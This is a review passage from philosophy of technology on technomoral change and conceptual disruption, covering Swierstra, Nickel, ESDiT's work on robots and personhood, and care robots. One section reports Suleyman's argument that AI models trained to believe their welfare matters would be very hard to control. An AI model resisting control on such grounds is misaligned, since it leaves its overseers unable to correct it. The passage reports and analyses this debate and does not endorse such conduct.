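Nickel (2025), in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, gives a separate reason to consider individuals. He does not mention Lane, but he argues against the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, whose conversation Lane says greatly influenced his own paper. Pleasants absorbed racist and homophobic attitudes as a boy in Britain and cannot remember giving them up, so he explains such changes through social structure. Nickel replies that people may forget small adjustments that still mattered. He adds that external forces alone cannot easily explain why a society remains undecided, for instance about whether to regulate the algorithms that polarise social media users. In his view, such indecision arises partly because individuals are perplexed.

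He mainly criticizes what he calls the Simple Change Model, in which most people in a society give up one set of values and adopt another. He contrasts it with two other patterns. In one, emergent change, people acquire values for a new setting without giving up their old ones. His example is Jones, a Californian teenager in the 1990s who goes online and comes to value playfulness and open access there. Jones feels no disruption because he has lost no moral routine. Any conflict comes later, when the values of the new setting meet those of the wider society.

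In differential change, groups start with different values and move in different directions. One of Nickel's examples is the pill, which did not simply mean sexual freedom for Black Americans because it arrived after a history of slavery and alongside forced sterilisation. Another is polarisation on social media, where people drift towards more extreme values without noticing and the trouble starts when they confront one another. The earlier paper had presented social media as an exception, but Nickel uses them here to illustrate one of the standard patterns.

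Nickel says that Swierstra's theory implicitly assumes a widespread shift from one set of routines to another. This is a fair reading of the obesity pill scenario, but less so of the force-field picture. Nickel keeps the term "moral routines" but does not use "soft impacts". He adds a clearer account of why a change may cause no conflict for years. He concedes that his categories are stylised and that researchers still have to test them against historical and future cases.

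Other writers do not always distinguish disruption from quiet change. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on technologies for managing emergencies, combines Swierstra's 2013 paper with the work of Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel. It lists three ways in which value change can be disruptive: immediate uncertainty, public controversy, and quiet adjustment to new routines. The third is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the 2022 paper, which was to distinguish disruptive change from calm change.

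### Disorientation and the means of coping

Hopster returned to the definition five years after his first attempt. In *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose*, Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren (2026) set out to identify the technologies that need extra ethical scrutiny because they are disruptive. They stress that such technologies strain people's ability to find their way among norms and values (normative orientation) and their ability to coordinate their actions. They also stress that the resources for overcoming these difficulties may be unequally available.

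Deepfakes, one of their examples, can illustrate all three points. A viewer may no longer know when she is entitled to believe a video or blame the person in it. A jury or an electorate may then find it harder to act together because its members do not trust the same evidence. A large newspaper can pay specialists to check a recording, while a teenager whose classmates circulate a fake of her probably cannot.

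Disorientation had earlier been one feature of social disruption among several, but now it had a central place. Hopster had written in 2021 that disruptive technologies make people lose their bearings, and *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, a chapter of ESDiT's 2023 textbook, described social disruption as "provoking normative disorientation". Because only a group can fail to coordinate, coordination also supplies the social element that Lane had found missing from the epistemic account, whether or not Anderson and colleagues had his objection in mind.

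Hopster changed his position on whether disruption is bad. In 2021 he saw no conceptual reason to call it good or bad. In 2026 he and his co-authors hold that the burden of disruption counts against a technology, at least in a narrow sense, even if the technology eventually contributes to moral progress. This is close to Swierstra's view that destabilisation is both a burden and an opportunity.

The emphasis on resources goes further beyond Swierstra, who had recommended resilience and "coping" without asking who had the means for them. Those means matter in the history of the pregnancy test, where a woman who could travel to another town could avoid gossip that others had to endure. *Rethinking disruptive technologies* (2026) similarly argues that disruptive technologies put pressure on people to adapt, and that because the abilities and resources for adapting are uneven, the benefits and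 harms are uneven too and help sustain existing inequalities. Nickel and colleagues had already noted that people face different questions. The newer work adds that people facing the same question may have very different means of dealing with it.

The term "soft impacts" does not appear in the abstract or keywords of the 2026 definition, but the idea is still recognisable, since disorientation is qualitative and hard to trace to a technology alone. The new vocabulary may avoid some of the disadvantage that Swierstra saw in the word "soft", because a policymaker could find it harder to dismiss evidence that people can no longer coordinate than a complaint about the loss of friendship.

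### Methods for assessing disruption

In spring 2026, ESDiT advertised two postdoctoral projects on how to assess disruption in practice. 4TU.Ethics' *Postdoctoral Researcher in Ethical Assessment of Technology-Driven Social Disruption* describes the Twente project, which is to produce "practically applicable, and validated" methods. Its planners think existing approaches concentrate too much on individual impacts, isolated design choices and fixed lists of values. They want to examine changes in institutions, social relations and the shared ideas that shape what people expect of one another. The job board University Positions lists Brey as the contact and 1 September 2026 as the preferred start of the three-year post, only a few months before ESDiT ends.

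In the companion project, the researcher is to draw up criteria for a successful method and then revise an existing method or devise a new one. According to Eindhoven University of Technology's *Postdoc in Ethics of Technology*, ethicists have no systematic understanding of what makes a method adequate when a technology is changing the concepts and social setting they rely on.

The two job descriptions mention neither Swierstra nor soft impacts, but their criticism of existing approaches resembles his 2015 criticism of technology assessment. His scenarios are also obvious candidates for the Eindhoven researcher to examine. Validation will be the hardest part. Researchers can check a method's forecasts against history by asking whether it would have identified the ventilator or the pill as disruptive. Its moral verdicts are harder to check because doing so again raises Swierstra's question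 of which standard to use.

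## From changing morals to contested concepts: robots and AI, 2021 to 2026

Swierstra and Nickel studied what happens to moral norms when a technology unsettles them. ESDiT's founders wanted to study concepts as well, and the programme's 2023 textbook presents the results of its first few years. In the first chapter, *Introduction*, Van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues cite Swierstra's 2013 paper again after their opening passage on the contraceptive pill, for the idea of technomoral change. They then say that their book goes "a step further" by examining how technology disrupts the concepts philosophers use. They use "technomoral change" only for changes that technology triggers in morality, which is half of what Swierstra meant by it.

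### Gaps, overlaps and misalignments

Van de Poel and colleagues define conceptual disruption as a challenge to the meaning of a concept, which may lead people to revise the concept. People often notice a disruption because they no longer know how to classify something, as when doctors could not say whether a patient on a ventilator was alive. They may still keep the old concept or make it more precise.

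A conceptual gap exists when people have no adequate concept for something new. Many people are upset when someone kicks a humanoid robot or abuses a voice assistant, which would make sense if the machine were a person. But critics also want companies to redesign assistants that answer insults politely in a female voice, because such answers could encourage misogyny. It seems improper to treat a person as something to redesign. Van de Poel and colleagues conclude that people seem to lack a concept for things that call for both responses. The gap may be smaller than they suggest, since people sympathise with dogs and also hold breeders responsible for the traits they select.

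In a conceptual overlap, two conflicting concepts both seem to apply. In *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, the textbook's final chapter, Hopster and his co-authors give the example of social robots, which people perceive as in some sense alive while knowing that they are not.

A conceptual misalignment is harder to notice, because people can apply the concept without difficulty even though doing so conflicts with their values. Hopster and his co-authors interpret a warning by the AI researcher Joanna Bryson as describing such a misalignment. People could easily come to regard robots as moral patients, beings whose treatment matters for their own sake. Bryson thinks encouraging people to see robots as human could seriously disrupt government and the economy.

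The chapter concedes that the same case can often fit under more than one heading. Someone might say that the lifelike robot falls under two conflicting concepts, or that no concept yet fits it. The choice matters because the first description suggests choosing between existing concepts, while the second suggests inventing a new one. Disruption also depends on what people believed beforehand. A community that already attributes agency to objects would find a lifelike robot much less confusing.

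### Repairing concepts

In response, the textbook proposes conceptual engineering, the deliberate assessment and improvement of concepts. Hopster and his co-authors illustrate it with Pluto. New technology revealed many objects of similar size beyond Neptune, and astronomers expected to find hundreds more. They could accept that the solar system had hundreds of planets or redefine "planet" to exclude these objects. The International Astronomical Union redefined the word, so Pluto stopped being a planet.

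Philosopher Peter Strawson's old objection is that redefining a term only changes the subject. Hopster and his co-authors accept that the astronomers changed the subject, but reply that science was better off with the new one. This reply works well for astronomers, who share a purpose and have a body that can vote on definitions, but people arguing about what a person is have neither. In the chapter, Hopster and his co-authors ask who should decide in such cases but don't answer.

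Van de Poel later argued, in *The distinction between generic and specific concepts and why it matters*, that philosophers can design specific concepts, but that designing generic ones is problematic for both practical and normative reasons. Generic concepts lack a clearly defined function, so people can try to change them only indirectly, by intervening in the larger set of concepts around them. "Brain death" looks like a specific concept and "person" like a generic one. If so, the success of "brain death" is weak evidence that philosophers could redesign "person".

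Hopster and Guido Löhr, a philosopher at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam who also contributed to the textbook, propose a more modest aim in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology* (2023). They argue that when technology disrupts concepts, people mostly try to keep them working rather than improve them. They call this conceptual adaptation. For example, the term "brain death" restored a clear line between life and death after ventilators had blurred it. It was no improvement on the vocabulary doctors had before ventilators, when nobody needed the term. Conceptual adaptation resembles what Swierstra called restabilisation, with concepts in the place of moral routines.

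Adaptation also raises the problem of choosing a standard, as Hopster and Löhr's example of love robots shows. On one view, a robot that behaves exactly like a human lover loves its owner. On another, love also requires the right feelings and intentions. Either view would give people a usable concept, and Hopster and Löhr expect companies that sell such robots to benefit from the first. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Lily Frank defend the second. They argue that someone too attached to a robot to look for a human partner may be missing a fuller relationship. This is a moral argument about what Swierstra would call a soft impact, and it gives more reason to prefer one view over the other than the need for a usable concept does.

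### Is a humanoid robot a person or a machine?

Suppose a widower lives with a humanoid robot that cooks for him and chats with him in the evenings. When his grandson kicks the robot, the widower is furious. The case shows how Swierstra's approach differs from that of the textbook's contributors, although neither he nor they use it to compare the two.

Someone following Swierstra would start with the family's relationships and the norms that hold them together. The widower's daughter used to visit on Sundays because he would otherwise have been alone. Now that he has the robot for company, she may feel free to come less often, or he may feel less entitled to ask her. If other families buy such robots, a daughter who refuses to get one may have to explain why she leaves her father alone all week. The robot may also hide his loneliness from her. Someone following Swierstra would also ask whether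 the kick points to a new norm in the family about how to treat robots. All of this could happen even if everyone agreed that the robot was a machine.

Someone following the textbook would ask why "person" and "machine" no longer settle how to treat the robot. Among adult humans, the concept of a person combines several things: a person deserves concern, has rights and can be held responsible. The robot arouses concern, but it may have no feelings to hurt, and nobody would hold it responsible for burning the dinner. There are at least three possible repairs:

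- People could extend "person" to the robot. They would then have to decide whether it also has a person's rights and responsibilities.
- They could keep calling it a machine and explain the widower's anger in other ways, for instance by his attachment to the robot or by what the kick reveals about the boy.
- They could create a status between the two. Hopster and his co-authors mention degrees of moral status and "relational status", an idea that the philosophers David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh have advocated.

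If the robot feels nothing, keeping the word "machine" requires the least revision and explains most of what happened. Relational status fits the widower's attachment. But if status depended only on such attachments, a robot that nobody cared about would have no protection, which would be a serious fault if robots could suffer.

The conceptual approach is most useful when an institution has to classify the robot, such as when a court must decide whether the kick was damage to property or something worse. Swierstra's approach is better for detecting changes that don't affect how the robot is classified. Van de Poel and colleagues come close to his approach when they discuss Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people develop as persons through their relationships with others. From this perspective, the more pressing worry may be what happens to the widower's own personhood if the robot displaces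 human company.

The textbook sometimes describes a change in norms as a change in concepts. In the final chapter, Hopster and his co-authors say that secularisation, individualisation and contraceptives led most people to conclude that concepts such as chastity were no longer useful, and that concepts such as trust and openness should replace them. But people still understand what "chastity" means. Most have stopped demanding it, and Swierstra's account of the pill describes this change better. Hillenbrink and Löhr (2026) write in *Do New Technologies Change Our Moral Norms?* that technologies push people to rethink their norms by disrupting familiar ideas. The ventilator did this, but the home pregnancy test changed norms without raising new doubts among its users about what pregnancy was.

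### Changing concepts or changing beliefs

If people did start calling the widower's robot a person, they might have changed their concept of a person or only their beliefs about robots. Löhr raised this question in the title of *Do socially disruptive technologies really change our concepts or just our conceptions?* (2023). A conception is an interpretation of a concept. For instance, John Rawls held that people can share the concept of justice but have different conceptions of what it requires.

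Suppose two people agree that a person must be conscious but disagree about whether a particular robot is. Better evidence about the robot might settle their disagreement. If one of them decides that consciousness is unnecessary, they disagree about what it takes to be a person, and no test of the robot will settle that. Even then, they may share a general concept of a person as someone with a special moral standing and differ only in their conceptions of it. If most disputes about technology are of these kinds, technology disrupts concepts less often than the textbook's examples suggest.

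The textbook partly accepts this. It suggests social media may have left the concept of a democratic public sphere intact while producing several competing conceptions of it. It also counts challenges to conceptions as possible conceptual disruptions, which makes the term so broad that many ordinary disagreements could qualify.

Hopster and Löhr make the question less pressing by looking at how concepts are connected. One of their examples is from 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems and described such systems as "digital minds" that their creators could not control. AI ethicists at the DAIR Institute replied that this language attributed agency to machines when the people who built them were responsible. People usually infer that an agent is answerable for what it does. If they call an AI system an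 agent and keep making that inference, its developers may escape blame, whether or not the word "agent" has changed its meaning.

*Socially Disruptive Technologies and Conceptual Engineering*, by Veluwenkamp, Hopster and colleagues, introduces a 2024 special issue of *Ethics and Information Technology*. It defines conceptual engineering as introducing, eliminating or revising "words and concepts". Because this definition includes words, philosophers can propose a change in how people talk about AI without first settling whether it would alter a concept. But the definition does not establish that technology changes concepts as deeply as ESDiT's founders expected.

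### The dispute over cruelty to AI models

In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them. Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models* (October 2026) that the ban covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reported in December that he later called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", arguing that models that learn in training that their welfare matters would be very hard to control.

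The following analysis of the dispute in ESDiT's terms is an inference, not a report of its researchers' views. Anthropic and Suleyman could both accept that a moral patient is a being that can suffer, and differ only in how sure they are that language models cannot. Their dispute over whether a language model is a moral patient would then be about the models and not the concept, so it would not be the conceptual disruption it first appears to be. Suleyman's argument about control is closer to a misalignment. Like Bryson, he warns about what would happen if people treated machines as moral patients, and this warning applies whether or not the machines can suffer.

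Anthropic also introduced its rule without deciding what its models are. Swierstra's approach suits this part of the case better, because a norm about how to treat a machine has appeared while the machine's status is still in doubt. He would probably ask whether users will come to see cruelty to a chatbot as bad manners, a fault of character or a wrong done to the model. The textbook could help distinguish these possibilities, but people may settle into a new routine before philosophers agree on the concept.

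### Care robots and moral resilience

Whatever people decide about the status of robots, many will have to work with them. In *Technomoral Resilience as a Goal of Moral Education*, Bauer and Hermann (2022) developed their Delft talk into a proposal for preparing people for that work. ESDiT funded Hermann's part of the paper, which is among the clearest examples of ESDiT researchers building on Swierstra.

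They expect robots to bring three moral changes to the care of elderly people. The first is in the meaning of "good care", which many people think only humans can provide. The second is in who is responsible. They think a nurse who uses a robot to lift a patient shares responsibility for the patient's safety with the robot, though they do not claim that a robot can bear responsibility alone. The third is in how caregivers see themselves. A nurse who used to feel solely responsible for her patients may no longer be sure what her role is.

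Bauer and Hermann take from Swierstra the sequence of destabilisation and restabilisation, several of the mechanisms behind it, and the idea of moral resilience. Specialists in nursing ethics had mostly studied resilience as a way for individuals to get through particular dilemmas, such as deciding whom to treat first, while Swierstra had in mind a long process of moral change. Bauer and Hermann connect the two in what they call "technomoral resilience": a nurse needs to cope with change without losing confidence in her own moral judgment, and the practice of care needs to recover when robots disrupt it.

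They want schools and professional courses to teach it by training moral imagination, critical reflection and the ability to keep acting as a moral agent under strain. Students might build a model of a future nursing home or play through a scenario in a video game. A resilient nurse would give the lifting robot a task, watch how this affected the patient and their relationship, and then adjust the task, rather than refuse the robot or accept it uncritically.

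Bauer and Hermann also go beyond Swierstra, who declined to appeal to timeless principles, by holding that some moral demands are universal, such as prohibitions on murder and lying. They add that resilient practices must continue to fulfil the core functions of morality: coordinating people's interactions and helping them flourish. This gives them a partial test for distinguishing moral learning from mere habituation. A nursing home would fail the test if its residents grew used to having almost no human company but were not flourishing. The test is only partial because people disagree about what flourishing is, and robots may change their views of it. Bauer and Hermann expect that robots could also change the standards of good care.

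Bauer and Hermann report no trial of the teaching they propose. The closest evidence they cite is research suggesting that learning about ethical theories can reduce moral distress among healthcare professionals. But a nurse might feel less distress because she understands her situation better or because she has stopped objecting to it. They recognise a related danger, that employers could use the idea of resilience to make individuals carry the burden of bad working conditions. They therefore call for better pay for care workers and accept that opposing a technology is sometimes the better response.

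Swierstra appears to have written little about AI. The topics that Maastricht University lists for him range from cloning to neuroscience but include neither AI nor robotics. The closest item is a 2015 grant for the project "Safeguarding long-term stakeholdership in smart cities", about cities that use digital technology to manage their services. He mentioned drones and humanlike robots in his papers, but only as brief examples. The university's list is not a full bibliography, so he may have written more. Other people did most of the work described here that applies his ideas to care robots and AI.
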